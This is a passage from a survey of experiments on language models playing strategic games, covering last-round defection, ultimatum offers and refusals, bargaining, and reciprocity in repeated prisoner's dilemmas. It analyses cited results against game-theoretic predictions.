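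If selfish agents know that period 10 is the last, they should attack by then, but Chupilkin's payoff ranking doesn't determine how much earlier. Suppose payoffs add up over the periods, and an agent in period 9 can either attack a peaceful opponent now or wait and face mutual attack in period 10. If the payoffs are 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 3 for mutual peace, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked while peaceful, attacking now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 3 + 1 = 4, so the agent should attack now. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which have the same order, attacking now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3 + 2 = 5, so both agents can hold back until period 10. We would therefore expect a war rate of 100% even from agents who realise only that they should attack in the last period.

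The agents' written explanations are better evidence of longer reasoning. Gemini worked back from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that it should attack from the start. Chupilkin classified 27% of explanations as backward induction when the end was known, compared with 1% in the two-agent games with an unknown end. However, the answer format put the action before the reasoning, so some explanations may have justified choices the models had already made.

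### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso told models how many rounds they would play and recorded how often they cooperated in each. The results for six of the 25 models in ten-round games were:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
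| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds and none of its tenth rounds. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player cooperates to keep the opponent cooperating and then exploits it at the end. But the model may have defected simply because nobody could punish it after round 10. Its opponents were all programs, and defecting only in the last round is the best reply to some of them, including tit-for-tat. Affonso's experiment does not show whether Gemini would defect earlier against an opponent that anticipated its final defection.

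GPT-5 Nano's play is closest to the equilibrium prediction, but it may defect in every round of any such game. Testing this would require games with an unknown end, but Affonso always stated the number of rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10% to 20%. Some of its opponents were programs that defected often, so the average probably understates how often it cooperated with cooperative opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player scores higher by defecting in the last round whatever the opponent does, so uncertainty about the opponent can't make cooperating rational for such a player. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction to these decisions.

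These percentages pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the others, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. If two players take 35 each, neither can gain by taking more, even in the last round. Zero cooperation is therefore the wrong benchmark for the ten games combined. The difference between Claude and Gemini is still informative, since both played the same kinds of games against programs.

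Older models also changed their play as a game neared its end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of ten-round games among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma reported in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Mixtral chose to defect in round 3 because there were no future rounds in which reciprocity could matter. The paper calls this a sophisticated understanding of backward induction, but Mixtral's argument covered only the last round.

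In an example from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose quantities in a game where the one-round equilibrium is 5 each, though both would earn more at 3.75 each. One agent chose 4.5 in round 9, the second-to-last round, and 5.25 in the last round. 5.25 is the exact best reply to an opponent choosing 4.5. Full backward induction would have led both agents to choose 5 from the start.

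### Recognising a finite game without working backward

A model might also defect because it has learned that cooperation tends to fail in games with a known end, without reasoning backward from the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this possibility with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. Four players each received 20 tokens in every round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, but the group as a whole gained.

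The largest, 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens when the end was unknown than when it was known, depending on the temperature. But when Teo made the last round explicit, the model contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. Backward induction starts with the last round, so a model that doesn't change its behaviour there is probably not using it. Teo concludes that the model had a general response to finite games. Smaller versions, and versions without instruction training, did not respond to the horizon.

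Models began responding to the expected length of a game only fairly recently. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the chance of another round had little effect on how much GPT-3.5 cooperated and no effect on how much GPT-4 did, although it strongly affects cooperation among people.

Researchers can also misjudge cooperation if they are wrong about what the players know. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an earlier version of their study for this reason. Their models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and still cooperated 89% to 95% of the time near the end. The earlier version compared this with backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. But the models had seen only the current round number, never the total, and without a known last round, their cooperation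 could have been part of an equilibrium.

### Why Claude attacked in one experiment and cooperated in another

In Chupilkin's games, Sonnet went to war in all 20 games with a known end, whereas in Affonso's, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 59% of last rounds. The model version may matter, but Chupilkin identifies it only as "Sonnet". In Affonso's games, Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by nearly half between rounds 9 and 10, while Sonnet 4.6's did not fall.

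Much of the gap could also come from counting wars per game rather than attacks per player. Suppose two copies of Sonnet 4.5 stay peaceful for nine periods and each then independently attacks with a probability of 47%, in line with that fall. War would break out in about 72% of games, because one attack is enough to start it. Even at that rate, 20 wars in 20 games would be very unlikely.

The payoffs have the same order in Chupilkin's game and the prisoner's dilemma, so their order is an unlikely explanation, but the way they were presented could matter. Affonso expressed payoffs as points, so a model could see that mutual cooperation produced the highest total. Chupilkin labelled outcomes from "best" to "worst" for the agent itself, which gives no total and may encourage the agent to consider only its own result.

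Chupilkin's agents also chose between "attack" and "do nothing", while Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters. Aggressive wording alone can't explain Sonnet's behaviour, because pairs of Sonnet agents never attacked under the same wording when the last round was unknown. The opponents also differed: Chupilkin's agents played copies of themselves, while Affonso's newer models played only programs. But a peaceful copy gives a model no more reason to attack than a cooperative program does.

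The rule that an attack ends the game may be more important. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector loses one point in that round and can respond in the next. In Chupilkin's game, the victim of an attack gets the worst outcome and cannot respond. An agent that expects an attack by period 10 therefore has a strong reason to attack first. This could explain why the known end mattered so much, but Chupilkin would need to remove the rule to test it.

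### What models do in the centipede game

The centipede game also ends when one player acts selfishly, but the players move in turn, so neither has to fear a simultaneous attack. Saponara and colleagues asked eight models for a choice at every move, with reasoning switched off, and used the probabilities of each model's first token to calculate how likely it was to take and end the game.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose to take at most of the moves, as backward induction prescribes. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23% on a test of whether they understood the game, so their choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

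GPT-5.1 was much more cooperative. When the game ended with an even split, it always passed, even at move 6, where passing gives B a smaller equal share instead of 180. When the game ended with nothing for either player, its probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from move 3 onward. Taking at move 3 fits backward induction, but it is also the best choice for a player who thinks the opponent's chance of passing next is below 5/11.

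Backward induction gives the same answer for both endings, and most models behaved similarly in both. This doesn't show that they reasoned backward, since a model that ignored the ending would also behave similarly in both. People were more cooperative when the game could end in an even split.

Models might do better if they could reason before answering. In all three pairs of models that Affonso compared, the reasoning version scored higher on a strategic-depth index that included two centipede games. Affonso does not report separate results for those games, so the improvement may have come from other parts of the index.

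### A known last round in chicken

A round of chicken has three equilibria, so a known last round doesn't determine how the drivers will play. They can choose the last round's equilibrium based on earlier play, to reward or punish each other.

Suppose two drivers play ten rounds with the payoffs from Kundu and colleagues' game, in which each driver loses 10 in a crash. They both swerve for eight rounds, then take turns going straight in rounds 9 and 10. If one driver goes straight before round 9, the other goes straight in every remaining round and the offender swerves. The offender gains 1 at first but then loses 1 in each of at least two rounds, instead of breaking even over them, so going straight early leaves that driver worse off.

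The punishment is credible because one driver swerving while the other goes straight is an equilibrium of each round. The whole plan is therefore subgame-perfect, even though both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium of a single round. Another subgame-perfect plan is for the same driver to go straight in all ten rounds while the other always swerves. Benoit and Krishna proved in 1985 that, under certain conditions, long but finite games with several one-round equilibria can support a very wide range of outcomes.

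Backward induction from a deadline in a crisis leads to war only under certain payoffs. Chupilkin ranks doing nothing while the other side attacks as the worst outcome, so a selfish agent attacks in the last period. If mutual attack were the worst outcome, an agent that expected an attack would do better to yield.

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round games of snowdrift, which has the same payoff order as chicken. Two cooperators get 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 1, and two defectors get nothing. Both players were copies of one model and knew the number of rounds. The experimenters told each copy to be either cooperative or selfish, without revealing the other's personality. In the last round, the equilibria are for exactly one player to cooperate, or for each to cooperate with probability 1/3.

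Pairs of GPT-4o told to be cooperative always cooperated in the last round, although either player could have gained by defecting. Pairs of Mistral Large told to be selfish always defected and got nothing, although either could have earned 1 by cooperating. In both cases, the models followed their assigned personalities instead of playing an equilibrium.

GPT-4o's cooperation rate in the last round averaged roughly 42% to 51%, depending on what messages the players could exchange. An average near 50% doesn't show whether pairs reached a pure equilibrium, because it could result from exactly one player cooperating in every pair, which is a pure equilibrium, or from both players cooperating in half the pairs and both defecting in the rest, which is not.

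## Ultimatum and bargaining games: refusing an offer at a cost to oneself

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Many language models offer about half, far more than game theory predicts for selfish players. They differ much more in which offers they refuse, and few of those tested adjust their refusals to the payoff from refusing.

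### Refusal as a threat

Suppose the sum is 100 points and offers are whole numbers. A responder who cares only about points accepts an offer of 1, because refusing pays 0. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 99. Offering 0 can also be subgame-perfect, since the responder gets 0 either way and may accept. People often refuse unfair offers anyway (*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, 2025).

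Suppose the responder announces that they will refuse anything below 40. If the proposer believes this, the best offer is 40. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and a similar one exists for every other split. But if the proposer offers 10 anyway, refusing would cost the responder 10 and the proposer 90, and it would be too late to change the offer. A selfish responder would therefore accept, just as the second driver in sequential chicken would swerve rather than crash. A threat to retaliate that would also harm the person making it has the same structure.

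The threat becomes credible if the responder dislikes unequal splits enough. In a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, a player who gets less than the other subtracts α times the difference from their own payoff. Accepting an offer of x is then worth x − α(100 − 2x), and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses when

x < 100α/(1 + 2α).

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical range of α for people, which puts the lowest acceptable offer between about 27 and 33. For a responder with these preferences, refusing 20 is the best choice. A refusal is therefore evidence against the assumption that players care only about points, but it doesn't show that the responder failed to reason through the game.

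### What models offer

Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total, compared with an average of about 40% among people. OpenAI's newest models offered less.

Small open-weight models vary more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve of them in single-round games with 100 points. Seven offered between 47 and 51 on average, but the full range was 20 to 60. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average.

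A generous offer is a mistake for a selfish proposer only if the responder would have accepted less. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B both offered about 22 out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, so when proposing to a copy of itself, it would keep about 78. Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer up to 50, so two copies of it playing each other would usually end up with nothing.

### Which offers models refuse

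*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that models, like people, refuse low offers unless told to maximise their own payoff, but several experiments don't fit this summary.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for the smallest share of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs, which is the subgame-perfect answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also named lower amounts than people did, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. When the experimenters gave the models a persona, such as an occupation or an age, the responder's minimum changed significantly in about half of the comparisons, more often than choices did in any of the other games.

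Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, a small and now old model, accepted any positive offer, but they estimate its α at about 0.45, which would mean refusing anything below 24% of the total. The sums at stake ranged only from 2 to 10. With a sum of 3, the smallest positive offer is already a third of the total, so the estimate probably reflects the coarse steps between possible offers more than any dislike of unfairness.

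A model that refuses low offers may just have learned from published experiments that people reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing how many points the responder got for refusing. Each model played twenty games at each offer on a fixed schedule from 10 to 50 points. In the ordinary game, refusing earned nothing, so a selfish responder should accept every offer. In the other version, refusing earned 40 points, so a selfish responder should refuse offers up to 37, accept offers of 45 or more, and be indifferent at 40.

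The table gives the offer at which five of the models switched from refusing to accepting.

| Model | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | no clear switch | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |

When refusing an offer guaranteed a payoff of 40, Qwen2.5-14B became less willing to refuse. Qwen3-32B began refusing low offers, but only up to about the size that people refuse in the ordinary game, and it accepted offers of 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted even an offer of 10.

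Bin Tareaf credits only one of the twelve models with responding correctly to the new payoffs: R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before answering. It refused offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen2.5-7B arguably responded correctly too, since a model that switches at 40 loses no payoff whether it accepts or refuses an offer of exactly 40, but Bin Tareaf counts it as falling short.

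The only reasoning model did best, which suggests that reasoning may help, but it is one small model. We also can't infer much about current leading models from this experiment. It does show why a rejection rate alone can mislead. A model that refuses every offer seems unselfish in the ordinary game and seems to calculate well when refusing earns 40, although it behaves the same way in both.

The offers that models refuse may also differ from the ones they say they would refuse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B named a lower minimum acceptable offer than people did, but in Bin Tareaf's it refused offers of up to about a third of the total. The prompts differed, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. A proper test would ask a model for its minimum and then, in separate conversations, offer it slightly more and slightly less.

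Familiarity with the experiment can also lead to human-like refusals in other ways. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most tested models refuse offers more often, as it does with people. The paper suggests this may be because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well covered in training data.

Refusing can also be in a player's own interest if the players meet again, because it may bring better offers later. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) ran the game for ten rounds between model agents. The average offer fell from 40 points in the first round to 26.9 in the last, despite refusals, which peaked at 19% in round 7 and then dropped to about 2%. Responders with a fixed minimum would have refused more as offers fell below it. The late drop could mean that responders had been refusing to get better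 offers later and stopped when few rounds remained, but they may also have grown used to low offers.

### Fairness or fear of refusal

A proposer dividing 100 points might offer 40 because it wants a fair split, or because it expects the responder to refuse a lower offer. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks an offer of 10 has a 30% chance of acceptance, 30 has a 70% chance, 40 has a 90% chance and 50 is certain to be accepted. Its expected payoffs are 27, 49, 54 and 50, so 40 is the best of these offers. Offering 50 would earn it 4 points less on average, so the risk of refusal can't explain that choice.

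An experimenter can therefore ask a model for these probabilities, work out the offer that maximises its expected payoff, and compare that with the model's offer. The experimenter can also change the beliefs directly by telling the proposer that the responder is a program that accepts every offer. A selfish proposer should then offer 1.

In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other cannot refuse it, so a selfish player gives nothing. People give about 28% on average, according to *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They offer about 40% in the ultimatum game, and fear of refusal probably accounts for some of the difference.

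Fear of rejection seems to explain very little of what some models offer. GPT-4o gave $50 as dictator in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although the recipient could not refuse, and said it would accept $1 as a responder. If it expected other players to resemble itself, it had no strategic reason to offer more than $1 as either dictator or proposer. Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% as dictator in Zhang and colleagues' tests, almost the same as the 47% it offered in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game.

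Fairness and caution about refusal are easy to confuse as explanations for an offer. Corazzini and colleagues used Gemma-7B's ultimatum offers of 46% to 48% to estimate its guilt about getting more than the other player. This attributes the whole offer to fairness, when part of it could be caution. Gemma was willing to accept any offer, which makes caution less likely, but only a dictator game or a question about its beliefs would separate the two.

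Zhang and colleagues looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for a common cause of its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers. They told the model to play the dictator game either generously or selfishly and identified internal features that differed between the two conditions. Then they dropped the instruction and strengthened or weakened those features directly. Shifting the features toward the generous condition raised both gifts and offers, and shifting them toward the selfish condition lowered both. These changes hardly affected the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so they did not simply make it produce larger numbers.

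This is good evidence that something other than fear of refusal drives at least part of this model's ultimatum offers, but it may not be altruism. The push toward generosity also raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas an altruistic responder should accept less so that the proposer can keep more. A general pull toward equal splits would explain both effects, and that pull could be a preference for fairness or just a habit of answering "half".

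Moral reasoning is another possible explanation. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) describes players who consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, whichever role they had. Players who give this enough weight never offer less than they would accept themselves. GPT-4o's choices fit this rule, but so do those of any player who offers half and accepts $1. Gemma 2 9B broke the rule by offering 22 and refusing nearly everything.

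### Demands and counteroffers

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand a share of 100 points. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine who should get more.

Affonso found that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Two players who both did this would leave 18 to 36 points unclaimed, so either could have asked for more. The best reply to a demand of 41, for example, is 59. A low demand can still be sensible when the opponent is unpredictable. If the other player is equally likely to ask for 40 or 60, asking for 40 always earns 40, while asking for 60 earns 30 on average. If players can make only those two demands, the game is close to chicken, and asking for 40 is equivalent to swerving.

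When the cheaper models played one another, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, regardless of how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's willingness to cooperate in that game is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it will bargain.

Allowing counteroffers changes what a player loses by refusing. Suppose two players take turns proposing a split, and the total shrinks from 100 to 60 after the first refusal. If the second round is the last, the second player can then keep almost all of the 60. That player should therefore refuse anything much below 60 in the first round, and the threat to do so is credible even if the player doesn't care about fairness. If there is a third round with a total of 36, the first player makes the last proposal. The second player must then offer 36 in round 2 and can keep only 24, so the first player offers 24 at the start and keeps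 76.

The equilibrium offer falls from 60 to 24 when one round is added, while an equal split is 50 in both cases. Comparing the two versions would be a good test of whether models work backward or just divide evenly. Affonso ran a five-round game of this kind but does not report its results separately.

Research on price negotiations suggests that models respond weakly to such changes in bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios that gave one side an advantage. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to start from the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and aim for fixed points, whatever their leverage. More capable models did not negotiate better.

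### Does toughness pay?

A player who never concedes does well against players who do. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* using a meta-game, in which each player only chooses which agent to send to negotiate. They had nine language model variants and several other programs bargain over items that each side valued differently, and used the results to estimate the payoff for each pairing. The meta-game is in equilibrium when neither side would gain by sending a different agent.

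OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid program called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. These rankings apply to older models and to the agents on the list. Adding a new agent could change the equilibrium. Even if the choice of agents is in equilibrium, the agents themselves may not bargain as theory prescribes.

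Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared toughness and efficiency in a trading game. They put 216 people into groups of three and gave each player ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing trades, nine per game, and the other two could accept or refuse. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the others' values after every response.

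In an example from Qian and colleagues, a blue chip is worth $0.20 to the seller and $0.90 to the buyer. Trading five blue chips for five green ones would gain the seller $1.50 and the buyer $2.00. If the seller asks for eight green chips instead, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer only $0.50. The total gain is the same, but if a blue chip is actually worth $0.70 to the buyer, the buyer would lose money by accepting and should refuse.

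Qian and colleagues could not calculate an exact equilibrium for this game. They measured efficiency against the largest total gain possible if everyone's values were known and nobody ended up worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of that gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people achieved 59% and language models up to 62%, with GPT-4o ahead of Gemini.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left a lot for the other side, and other copies usually accepted them. People's proposals followed fairness norms more closely but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents bargained hardest and were often turned down, yet they created the most value. They lost a turn with each refusal but learned something about the other players' values.

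Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how well tough proposals would work against people. The Bayesian agents assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off. People who turn down a $0.50 gain because the seller is making $3.00 would violate that assumption, and could make the same proposals much less profitable.

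## Whether models return cooperation and punish defection

Most recent language models return cooperation and punish defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, often firmly enough that a selfish opponent does better by cooperating. Some rarely cooperate again after an opponent defects, which protects them from exploitation but can let one accidental defection end cooperation for the rest of the game.

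### How much punishment is enough

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players using the grim strategy can sustain cooperation if the probability q that each round is followed by another is at least 1/2. The threat to defect forever is credible because a player who expects permanent defection does best by defecting too, so this equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it deters defection only if the game is expected to last longer. A player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gains 2 points at first (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so defecting has no net benefit if 3q ≥ 2, or q ≥ 2/3.

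But tit-for-tat's threat isn't fully credible. Suppose two players use it, q is 0.9, and one of them defects. If the other retaliates, they will take turns defecting, and the retaliator can expect about 26 points from then on. Ignoring the defection would restore mutual cooperation, worth 30 points. A selfish player would rather forgive, so tit-for-tat, though a Nash equilibrium here, is not subgame-perfect.

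Retaliation can deter defection even when it isn't certain. If an opponent retaliates with probability r and then resumes cooperating, a single defection lowers the defector's later payoff by 3qr on average, so defecting gains nothing when r is at least 2/(3q). At q = 0.9 that threshold is 74%, so a player can forgive about a quarter of defections and still deter them. The punishment must depend on what the other player does, because players have no reason to cooperate if they will be punished either way.

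### How models respond to the opponent's last move

Affonso calculated how often each of 25 models cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The last two columns below show the average payoff per round that an opponent would get by always cooperating or always defecting, calculated from those rates and the payoffs above.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent's payoff from cooperating | Opponent's payoff from defecting |
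|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

Always cooperating has a higher estimated payoff than always defecting against 17 of the 25 models, and more than twice the payoff against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These estimates are rough because Affonso's rates pool ten different games and many kinds of opponent.

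Responses like those of Claude and Gemini could be part of a cooperative equilibrium if players didn't know which round would be last, but Affonso's players did know. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection fits an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma whether or not players know the last round. However, it doesn't deter opponents from defecting, because GPT-5 Nano also defects against those who cooperate.

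DeepSeek R1 returns cooperation, but too weakly to keep a selfish opponent from defecting. It cooperates only half the time after its opponent cooperates, and nearly a quarter of the time after its opponent defects.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards defecting. Affonso's claim that no equilibrium strategy matches this pattern is too strong for games in general, since yielding to a driver who goes straight is the best reply in chicken. Two of the ten pooled games also reward doing the opposite of what other players do: the harvesting game described earlier, and one in which players want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. Affonso doesn't give Llama's response rates for each game, so we can't tell whether the model rewards defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

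Tit-for-tat may describe Gemini 3 Flash's play better than the grim strategy, to which Affonso likens it in calling the model a "grudge-holder". Both strategies defect straight after an opponent defects, but if the opponent returns to cooperation, tit-for-tat cooperates again while grim keeps defecting. A tit-for-tat player that always defected in the last of ten rounds would cooperate after about 89% of its opponents' cooperative moves, if those were spread evenly over the match. Gemini 3 Flash, whose cooperation drops sharply in the last round, did so after 83.6%, which suggests that it rarely kept defecting against opponents that had returned to cooperation.

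If neither player defects, a match can't show whether a model would punish defection. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier to sort older models' play into four strategies. Three of these are always cooperating, tit-for-tat and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that did well and changes one that did badly. All three cooperate throughout when they meet one another, so a match without defections also can't show which of them a model is using.

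### Reciprocity when the game may soon end

If models cooperate because they expect future rewards, they should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven tournaments, in which models made 31,949 decisions. Depending on the tournament, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the models knew this chance. No match could exceed 30 rounds.

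Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten programs, including tit-for-tat and grim, and two language models. All 24 players met one another. Types that scored well then gained copies and types that scored badly lost them, over five phases. The cooperation rates of the newer pair of models were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
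| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium at the two lower probabilities (q = 0.9 and 0.75) but not at the highest (q = 0.25). Gemini's behaviour fits this prediction, but three probabilities are too few to show whether the model switches near the threshold of 1/2.

GPT-4o mini did the opposite, cooperating most in the tournament where matches were expected to be shortest. It disappeared by the third phase of that tournament, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 survivors were copies of a tit-for-tat variant that opens by defecting. When an opponent exploited GPT-4o mini and the match continued, it retaliated in five of six cases. But three matches in four ended after one round, so its opponents seldom faced retaliation.

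Survival is a coarse measure of success in these tournaments because the program rounded populations to whole players. A type with two copies had to score roughly 12% above average to gain a copy or 13% below to lose one. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no population changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and all of these models are now old.

The models wrote down their reasoning before each move, and one mistake suggests that this reasoning affected what they did. Gemini almost never cooperated in the 75% tournament, but in one case when it did, it had wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds on average rather than 1.3.

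Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that OpenAI's models retaliated against 76% of defections when their reasoning discussed the opponent's strategy, and against none when it didn't. They conclude that thinking about the opponent's mind lets these models deter by punishment. However, a model that has already decided to retaliate would naturally mention what the opponent did, so the decision could cause the discussion of the opponent instead. Gemini retaliated 85% of the time even without such reasoning.

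A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, which cooperated again 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. If Claude's response rates all held against a player that always defected, that player could expect about 33 points from a match against Claude with no round limit, while one that always cooperated could expect about 30. Claude was therefore exploitable, but it grew from four copies to five while GPT-4o mini fell to three, because the tournament had no player that always defected.

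### Accidents and forgiveness

Everything so far assumes that players do what they intend and see what the other has done. If each move instead has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, two grim players will make their first error after about 50 rounds on average, and after that will cooperate only by mistake.

After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a very long game, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. If accidents are rarer, the players switch between combinations less often, but their long-run average stays the same.

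Occasional forgiveness can shorten cycles of retaliation. One of the programs in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments played tit-for-tat but forgave 10% of defections, which would end a cycle after ten rounds on average. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover faster, because after an accidental defection they both defect once and then return to cooperation. But a constant defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 against win-stay, lose-shift, an average of 3, so the strategy barely deters deliberate defection under these payoffs.

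In an early example of a model not forgiving, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. This could be a grudge, but it could also be payoff-seeking, because defecting earns the most against an opponent that will cooperate regardless. When the researchers told GPT-4 what the program would do, it defected in every round, which was the best reply. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3, so it could forgive when it had a reason to think a defection was accidental.

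GPT-4 also failed to take turns in battle of the sexes when playing with a program that alternated between the two options. It could predict the program's moves, and it coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict each move before choosing its own. Affonso ran the same game with newer models but reports only a coordination score averaged with other games, so it is unclear whether those models take turns.

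Newer models are more willing to resume cooperation, at least with a generous partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against two kinds of program. Generous programs rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate programs often exploited the model, but cooperated enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous programs and 17.7% with extortionate ones, and often described their play as tit-for-tat.

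Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner can lower a player's own payoff. In a long game, a selfish player does best against an extortioner by cooperating and accepting the smaller share. Claude explained its retaliation as an incentive for the other player to change. That makes sense against an opponent that can learn, but these programs followed fixed rules.

De Melo and colleagues also tested whether models were merely copying their opponents, with a game in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The newer models cooperated every time. Older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, cooperated only about 60% of the time, and some of their explanations were about matching the opponent's defection.

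A model may also forgive more readily if the opponent makes amends. In one test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the experimenters made one agent suddenly raise its output in the quantity-setting game described earlier. The second agent then raised its own output from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5. When the first agent cut its output to 2.5, below its cooperative share, the second returned to 3.75. This single example can't show whether the second agent would have done so without the concession.

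Affonso's rates suggest that an accidental defection could lead to long cycles of retaliation between current models. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 fell into alternating retaliation and each forgave 4.5% of defections, the cycle would last about 22 rounds on average. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.3%, it would last over 300. Both models may forgive an isolated defection more often than this, because the rates include many rounds against programs that defected persistently.

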